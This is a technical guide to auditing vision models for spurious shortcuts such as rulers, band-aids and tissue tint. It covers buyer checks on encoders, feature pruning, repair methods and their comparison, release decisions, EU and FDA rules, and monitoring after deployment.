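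### A procedure for the buyer

The buyer should first ask the vendor for the exact version of the encoder, the steps that prepare each image, and any written prompt. If the vendor only says that the product uses "a foundation model", the buyer can't audit the encoder separately and should record that gap.

A buyer with access to the encoder can run it on a fixed set of images from their own work and check which images have similar embeddings. If the nearest neighbours of a melanoma image share its ruler or camera more often than its diagnosis, that cue belongs on the list of suspects. A search for outlier neurons may add cues that the buyer's images don't contain. For each suspected cue, the buyer makes copies of the images with that cue edited and records how far the embedding moves.

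These saved shifts make it easier to audit the finished model. If the product puts a linear classifier with weights $w$ on the embedding $\Phi$, adding cue $c$ changes the score by exactly

$$\Delta f = w^\top\big(\Phi(x+c)-\Phi(x)\big)$$

Suppose pasting a ruler into an image shifts its embedding by (0.4, −0.1, 0). With melanoma weights of (2, 1, 5), the log odds of melanoma rise by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the vendor retrains the classifier and the weights become (0.5, 1, 5), the same ruler adds only 0.1. The buyer can calculate the new effect without running the encoder again, but should keep the shift for every image rather than just the average, in which increases and decreases can cancel.

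Even if the classifier uses a cue, the effect may be small. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier on DINOv3, a recent encoder, used the railway tracks to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. Correcting this raised average accuracy across the groups only from 96.4 to 97.2 percent. The buyer therefore still needs intervention tests and accuracy figures for each group, both for the complete product.

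Any later update can undo these results. How much the buyer has to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New encoder version | The whole audit, since the saved shifts no longer apply |
| Retrained classifier | Score changes from the saved shifts, then the tests of the complete product |
| New resizing or compression software | The same images with old and new processing, comparing scores and errors |
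| New prompt or answer options | Accuracy by group, and the test without images |
| New camera or site | Accuracy by group on newly labelled images |

### Pruning unused features as a precaution

Some inherited cues will escape the audit because the buyer has never seen them. Linhardt and colleagues propose weakening every feature that the buyer's own images hardly use. The buyer collects images that the model classifies correctly and for sound reasons, as far as heatmaps can show. The software then multiplies each neuron's activation $a_i$ by

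$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$ is the neuron's average squared activation on those images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. With $\lambda = 1$, a neuron for lesion borders with an average of 9 keeps 90 percent of its activation, while a neuron for coloured patches with an average of 0.01 keeps 1 percent. If a patch later raises that neuron's activation to 5, the next layer receives only 0.05. A neuron for a rare form of melanoma that is missing from the buyer's images would lose just as much.

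A second version of the method, PCA-EGEM, prunes combinations of neurons instead of single neurons, because one neuron can respond to both valid and spurious features. On the skin images with coloured patches, it was the only method that raised accuracy by more than 10 points when every image had a patch. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same, but the patches still had some effect. Neither form of pruning helped with mountain bikes, where the shortcut was a grey frame around the photograph. The original model relied on the frame only slightly, and pruning may have done more harm than good.

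The buyer can't measure the benefit without knowing the shortcut, so they have to choose $\lambda$ by a rule of thumb. Linhardt and colleagues suggest the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on the buyer's clean images by no more than 1 to 5 percent. They show the trade-off most clearly with a language model that classified film reviews, where they had planted a sentence in the reviews as a shortcut. Pruning lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.4 to 90.1 percent, but when every review contained the sentence, it raised accuracy from 50 to 88.8 percent.

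If the buyer knows the cue, targeted pruning can preserve more accuracy. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks was then 85.2 percent on the original photographs and 85.0 percent with a logo on every one. The pruning did not reduce accuracy on this task, but it could harm a product that has to read signs or labels.

Pruning can also help some groups and harm others. After Linhardt and colleagues pruned a classifier for blond hair, it recognised more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties, but fewer of those in blurred photographs or wearing hats. Hair is hard to see in those photographs, so the model had probably relied on weaker clues that pruning removed. The researchers suggest running both the original and pruned models after deployment and monitoring where they disagree.

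## Deciding on release, repair and rechecks

An audit usually finds some cues that affect the model's output, some that do not, and some that the auditor could not test. The team then has to decide what to do with the model. How much evidence that decision needs depends on what happens when the model is wrong and whether anyone would notice.

### Matching the checks to the stakes

The table lists suggested checks for four uses of a vision model. The suggestions are judgements based on how the methods have performed in experiments, not an official standard.

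| | Photo sorting | Factory inspection | Medical triage | Driving perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Attribution maps for the most-used classes | Attribution maps and errors, split by camera and production line | Attribution maps and neurons, repeated after setting aside each artifact found | Attribution maps and errors, split by weather, light, road type and country |
| Probing | Only for cues the search finds | Camera, line, processing software | Site, scanner, markings, age, sex and skin tone, at several layers | Weather, time of day, location, camera |
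| Intervention | Paste in or remove each cue found | Reprocess the same photographs; change lighting and background | Paste in, remove or generate every suspected cue | Move people and vehicles to other backgrounds; change weather and light |
| External test images | A few hundred photographs from another source | Parts with known defects from a line not used in training | Patients from at least three new sites, with extra images of rare groups | New cities, seasons and roads, filmed with the production camera |
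| Finding that blocks release | A forbidden cue decides a whole class, or produces offensive labels for people | Missed serious defects exceed the limit after a routine change | A forbidden cue can hide urgent cases, or a rare group remains untested | Detection of people depends on the background |

An undetected shortcut does limited harm in a photo archive, because people who search for boats will see the wrong results and can ignore them. It can do much more harm in a triage tool, because a patient whose scan the tool marks as not urgent may wait days before anyone looks at it. An untested group is therefore a reason to hold the model back in the triage column, but not in the photo column.

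Factories have an advantage in testing because they can photograph the same part again under different conditions. The anomaly detector that missed many more defects after the resizing software changed would have failed such a test within an afternoon.

The driving column is supported by the least evidence. Most experiments with these methods used classifiers that give one label per image, but a driving system must locate many objects in every video frame. An auditor would need a separate attribution map for each detected object. Also, a thousand frames of the same pedestrian count as roughly one independent test.

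For photo sorting, auditing the model from its outputs alone, without the search or the probing, may be acceptable. For triage, the missing search is a reason to ask the vendor for more access or to restrict how the hospital uses the model.

### Release, restriction, repair or rejection

The team can release the model if it meets every criterion they set in advance. If it fails any of them, they can restrict its use, repair it or reject it.

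Restricting a model's use works when staff or software can recognise the problem images. Suppose a group of clinics photographs 1,000 melanomas a year, 40 of them with a band-aid, and pasting in a band-aid changes 30 percent of correct melanoma predictions to benign. The model could miss up to 12 melanomas a year because of band-aids. The clinics could tell staff to remove band-aids first, or have software send every image with a band-aid to a dermatologist. If the software catches 95 percent of these images, two a year still reach the model and the expected number of misses falls to 0.6. That catch rate is realistic for band-aids, since a concept activation vector (CAV) separated them almost perfectly in Pahde and colleagues' skin images.

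Restricting the use of the tissue classifier that relied on tint would not help. Limiting it to the two hospitals in its training data would still leave errors, because it fails on cancer slides from one of them, hospital A. Every slide has a tint, so there is no subset of problem images to send to a pathologist. The remaining options are to repair the model or reject it.

Rejecting a model makes sense when it doesn't use the features it needs, or when the team can't obtain the images needed to check a repair. If every available melanoma image includes a ruler, the team can't measure whether a repaired model recognises melanomas without one.

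A clean audit still leaves some chance $p$ of a hidden fault. Let $B$ be the yearly benefit of a sound model compared with current practice, and $H$ the yearly harm of a faulty one. On average, release does more good than harm if

$$(1-p)B > pH \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose a sound model would prevent 20 missed melanomas a year and a faulty one would cause 50 more. Release would then prevent more missed melanomas than it causes, on average, if the chance of a fault is below 20/70, or about 29 percent. In the earlier example with invented audit results, the team put that chance at 30 percent before the audit and 13 percent after a clean result. On average, release would cause one extra missed melanoma a year at the first figure and prevent about 11 at the second.

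The weak point is $p$, because auditors estimate their detection rate from planted faults, which are often easier to find than real ones. It is safer to use the pessimistic end of the range, which in that example was 21 percent, still under the limit. The formula also lets a benefit to most patients outweigh serious harm to a few, so the team should apply it only to a model that has already met the limits for every group.

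### What the audit report should record

Someone who was not involved should be able to repeat the audit from its report. It should state the exact model version, the image processing, any prompt, the auditor's level of access, and the specification of permitted features, including those the experts disagreed on. It should also give the settings of each search, such as the layers and the attribution method, because searching a different layer might have revealed a different cue.

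For each suspected cue, the report should give the size of the effect and the number of independent patients or objects, not just a pass or fail. The example entries below are for a skin-lesion model and again use invented numbers.

| Cue | Test | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Pasted into 473 images | 1 prediction changed; upper limit 1% | Passed |
| Band-aid | Pasted into 300 melanoma images | 90 predictions changed (30%) | Failed; software diverts these images |
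| Ink mark | Erased from 22 images | No change; upper limit 13% | Inconclusive |
| Skin tone | Generated images | 40% of edits also altered the lesion | No valid test |
| Photographs from patients' phones | None | – | Not tested; use not permitted |

Without the last three rows, a reader would probably assume that the model had no problem with ink, skin tone or phones. Someone summarising the report could easily shorten "no change in 22 images" to "no effect", so the upper limit should stay beside that result. The report should also state how often the same procedure found planted faults, who made the release decision, and which changes will require a new audit.

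### Three ways to repair a model

The type of repair affects what an auditor has to recheck afterwards.

The first is to project out the cue. Developers fit a CAV $h$ for the cue and build its removal into the network. Unlike the removal used as a control for probes, this step puts the average for images without the cue in its place:

$$a' = a - \frac{(a-z)^\top h}{h^\top h}\,h$$

Here $z$ is the average activation of the clean images. If $h$ = (1, 0) and $z$ = (0.5, 1), an image with a ruler and activations (3, 2) becomes (0.5, 2), and so does a clean image with activations (0.7, 2). The two images no longer differ along $h$ in the input to later layers. The projection also removes any valid information that shares this direction. Developers often fine-tune the later layers afterwards, but Delzer and Bender warn that the earlier layers must stay fixed. Otherwise the network may learn to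 represent the cue along a new direction, which the projection does not remove.

Developers can instead give the rare groups more weight in training. If $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average error on group $g$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_g w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g$$

In ordinary training, $w_g$ is the group's share of the images, which is 1 percent for each small group in the symmetric datasets. With equal weights it would be 25 percent. During training, the Group DRO method raises the weights of groups with large errors. This has little effect on a model that has memorised its rare training images, because its error on them is already close to zero.

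The third repair is retraining on counterfactuals. A generator changes each training image just enough to alter the model's prediction, and a teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed. Suppose the generator turns a pink slide of healthy tissue purple, and the model now predicts cancer. The teacher judges the tissue still healthy, so the purple slide goes into the training set with the label "healthy". This adds images to the group that was too small, purple slides of healthy tissue. The method can work even if that group was empty, while the other two repairs generally can't.

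### How the repairs compared

Delzer and Bender applied five repairs to the nine faulty models they had trained. Besides the three above, they tested retraining only the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and fine-tuning with a penalty on the model's sensitivity to the CAV. The table shows average group accuracy in percent on the test images, with the best result in each row in bold. In this comparison, all the repairs that need group labels used the true labels. In the asymmetric datasets, the shortcut is rare in one class and evenly split in the other.

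| Shortcut | Before repair | Last layer retrained | Groups reweighted | Cue projected out | Sensitivity penalised | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | **94.5** |
| Brightness, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | **92.4** | 91.5 |
| Watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | **79.6** |
| Watermark, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | **86.6** |
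| Gender, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | **79.1** |
| Gender, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | **87.2** |
| Tissue tint, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | **81.3** | 78.7 |
| Tissue tint, asymmetric | 75.4 | **81.8** | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | **83.9** |

Retraining on counterfactuals was best in six of the nine cases and second in two. In the remaining case, the asymmetric tissue data, average accuracy stayed at 75.4 percent, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. The generated slides looked plausible, and the researchers could not explain the failure. Reweighting the groups, a much simpler repair, raised worst-group accuracy on the same data to 75.6 percent.

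The ranking also depends on the measure. By worst-group accuracy, counterfactuals were best in only four of the nine cases. On the symmetric tissue data, they gave higher average accuracy than projection (78.7 compared with 72.1 percent) but much lower worst-group accuracy (45.9 compared with 62.6 percent). A hospital that had set a minimum accuracy for every group would prefer the projected model, though it should probably accept neither. Even the best repairs often left a serious fault. No method raised worst-group accuracy above 52 percent on the symmetric watermark data or above 56 percent on the symmetric gender data.

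Several features of the comparison make the table unreliable as a general ranking. The comparison is not independent, because Delzer and Bender also co-wrote *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, which presents the counterfactual method. The teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which gave the counterfactual method information that the other repairs did not have. With a human teacher, four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images would mean 4,000 judgements, or about 11 hours at ten seconds each. Retraining the last layer was at a disadvantage because it normally uses held-out images, but here it had only training images, 32 in most cases, which the faulty models usually classified perfectly already. The researchers acknowledge this disadvantage and chose the design so that every repair would start from the same data.

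Imperfect group labels made some repairs harmful. On the follicle images, the sensitivity penalty raised average group accuracy from 72.5 to 79.8 percent with true labels, but lowered it to 68.8 percent with labels from SpRAy, many of which were wrong for the small groups.

### Rechecking a repaired model

Most repairs have settings, such as the layer or the strength of a penalty. Developers try many combinations and keep the one that does best on the validation images. Suppose 20 versions each classify a rare group correctly only half the time, and the validation set has two images from that group. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets both images right is $1 - 0.75^{20}$, or 99.7 percent. The chosen version may therefore be no better than the rest.

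Delzer and Bender's results show the same problem. When they projected out gender in the asymmetric hair-colour data, projecting at the first layer gave the highest validation accuracy, but projecting at the sixth gave the highest test accuracy. For the follicles, the model they selected had an average group accuracy of 76.6 percent on the test images. A different type of CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1 percent.

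The recheck needs images that the team did not use to find the fault, repair it or choose between repaired versions. Repeated attempts also need a stricter criterion, just as testing many groups does. If the team expects to try up to five repairs, it can allow each one a 1 percent chance of passing by luck instead of 5 percent, though this requires more images.

After a repair, the auditor first repeats the intervention test for the original cue. The measure that guided the repair is a poor substitute for this test, because a model can still respond to a cue after its sensitivity to the CAV has fallen to zero, as Pahde and colleagues' vision transformer did with timestamps. The auditor then measures accuracy for every group, including those that did well before the repair. After Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer of one brightness model using SpRAy's labels, its weakest group was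 one that had been large in the training data.

#### When reliance moves to another cue

A model can also pass all of these tests by relying on another spurious cue. Suppose a text marker correctly predicts the diagnosis in 98 percent of a set of X-rays, scan brightness in 95 percent, and visible signs of disease in 90 percent. If a model uses the marker, and developers project it out and retrain on the same images, the model can still score 95 percent from brightness alone, which is more than it would get from the signs of disease.

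On X-rays where brightness has no link to the diagnosis, the repaired model would do no better than guessing. The repair would still look successful, because pasting in markers would no longer change the predictions and ordinary accuracy would have fallen by only three points.

Delzer and Bender could not measure how often this happens, because they labelled only one shortcut in each dataset. Their data also contained other possible shortcuts, such as the background colour in the face photographs and the black bar on some healthy tissue slides, which projecting out the tint would not address.

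Balancing the groups for one cue doesn't balance them for another, and balancing for several quickly leaves too few images in some groups. With two classes and $k$ cues that are each present or absent, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups, so two cues give eight groups and three give 16. If two cues each disagree with the class in 2 percent of images, independently, both disagree in only 4 of every 10,000 images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies* reports that reweighting methods degrade sharply when several shortcuts divide the data like this. It also reports that retraining on counterfactuals scales well to several shortcuts, since the generator can change a different feature in each image.

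The recheck should include a new search for other cues as well as a test of the old one. Pahde and colleagues describe repair as a loop of revealing a bias, modelling it, revising the network and evaluating it again. After each revision, the auditor computes new attribution maps, because the old ones describe the earlier model, and refits any CAV from scratch. If clusters of the new maps now separate bright scans from dark ones, the auditor adds brightness to the list of suspected cues, and the experts decide whether the model may use it.

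### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and examined for possible biases. A recital in *AI Act Documents* adds that the data should have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system is meant to be used on. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

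As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

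The four uses in the table of checks fall under different rules. Photo sorting is usually not high-risk. For factory inspection, the 2026 regulation clarifies that AI intended only for quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function, so a system that checks phone cases for scratches is unlikely to count as high-risk. AI in machinery will come under the machinery rules instead, with equivalent requirements due by August 2028. Cars have their own legislation, which will have to adopt the AI Act's requirements over time.

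The 2026 regulation also adds Article 4a, which allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when they can't detect or correct a bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must delete this data once they have corrected the bias, or when its retention period ends, if that is sooner. An audit team may therefore be unable to keep sensitive labels for a later recheck and should plan to collect new ones.

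None of these provisions requires developers to inspect how a model reaches its decisions. Annex VII of the Act comes closest. It covers assessment by a notified body, an organisation authorised to check products before sale. If the notified body is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out its own. It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. *High-risk AI transparency* (2025) describes further powers that let oversight bodies obtain relevant information in confidence. These powers would allow an audit of a model's internals but would not make such audits routine.

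The US FDA publishes guidance on the evidence it expects from makers of medical devices. Such guidance does not create legally enforceable responsibilities, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, quoting the agency. It therefore can't require a company to inspect a model's internal reasoning, although a company that ignores it has to convince the agency in some other way.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers a product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects companies to validate performance across representative populations and to monitor for drift, meaning changes in performance over time. The guidance still appears to be a draft, on the FDA's list of guidance to finalise.

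The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers updates. The manufacturer uses such a plan to describe in advance which changes it will make to the model and how it will assess each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The assessment of every retrained version could include a search for new shortcuts.

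So a company could meet its legal duties with good data and performance tests alone. Those tests will expose a shortcut only if the test images include enough cases where the cue doesn't match the diagnosis.

### When to audit a deployed model again

A model that relies on a shortcut can work well for years and then fail without any change to the model. Let $q$ be the share of images in which the cue agrees with the class. If accuracy is $a_1$ on those images and $a_0$ on the others, overall accuracy is

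$$A = q\,a_1 + (1-q)\,a_0$$

A tissue classifier might be right on 99 percent of slides where tint and diagnosis agree and on 12 percent of the others. Its accuracy would then be 97 percent when $q$ is 0.98, 90 percent when $q$ is 0.90 and 73 percent when $q$ is 0.70. Opening a cancer ward at Hospital A might be enough to cause such a drop in accuracy.

Four kinds of change should therefore trigger a new audit, even if nobody has noticed any errors.

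- **A new site.** Staff, equipment and patients all differ at once. The hospital can first run the model silently, without showing its predictions to doctors, and compare them with the confirmed diagnoses.
- **A new scanner or camera.** A laboratory can scan the same tissue slides on both machines and compare the scores. Repeating X-rays would expose patients to extra radiation, so a hospital may have to compare matched patients instead.
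- **New software.** The site can compare the old and new processing on the same images, as a buyer would for a pretrained encoder, provided it has kept the raw files.
- **A different patient mix.** Age, severity, referral patterns and earlier treatment can all weaken or reverse a shortcut. The model that relied on chest drains, for example, would do worse if the hospital started scanning patients before treatment.

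The model needs at least a partial audit after any update from the vendor, or if the conditions of release are no longer met, for instance because clinics have stopped removing band-aids before taking photographs.

Sites do not always announce such changes, so the team also needs routine monitoring. A simple method is to track the share of positive predictions for each scanner. If the usual share is 12 percent and a scanner produces 500 images a week, the weekly share has a standard deviation of

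$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{500}} \approx 0.0145$$

An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound below 7.6 percent or above 16.4 percent. If nothing changes, one scanner should cause a false alarm about once every seven years, and 20 scanners should cause one every four or five months.

This alarm would miss the new cancer ward. A model that relies on tint would keep classifying hospital A's slides as healthy, so its share of positive predictions would stay the same while the true share of cancers rose. The team therefore also needs a regular sample of images with confirmed diagnoses, including some that the model marked as negative. If doctors follow up only the positive predictions, they will discover the false positives but may never learn about the missed cancers.

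In the EU, developers of high-risk systems will need a written plan for this kind of monitoring. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Systems on the market before the high-risk requirements take effect are largely exempt from them until their design changes significantly, so a major repair could bring an older model under the full rules.

The plan should name someone with the authority to switch the model off, and describe how the site will work without it. For a triage tool, radiologists may go back to reading scans in order of arrival until the new audit is complete.
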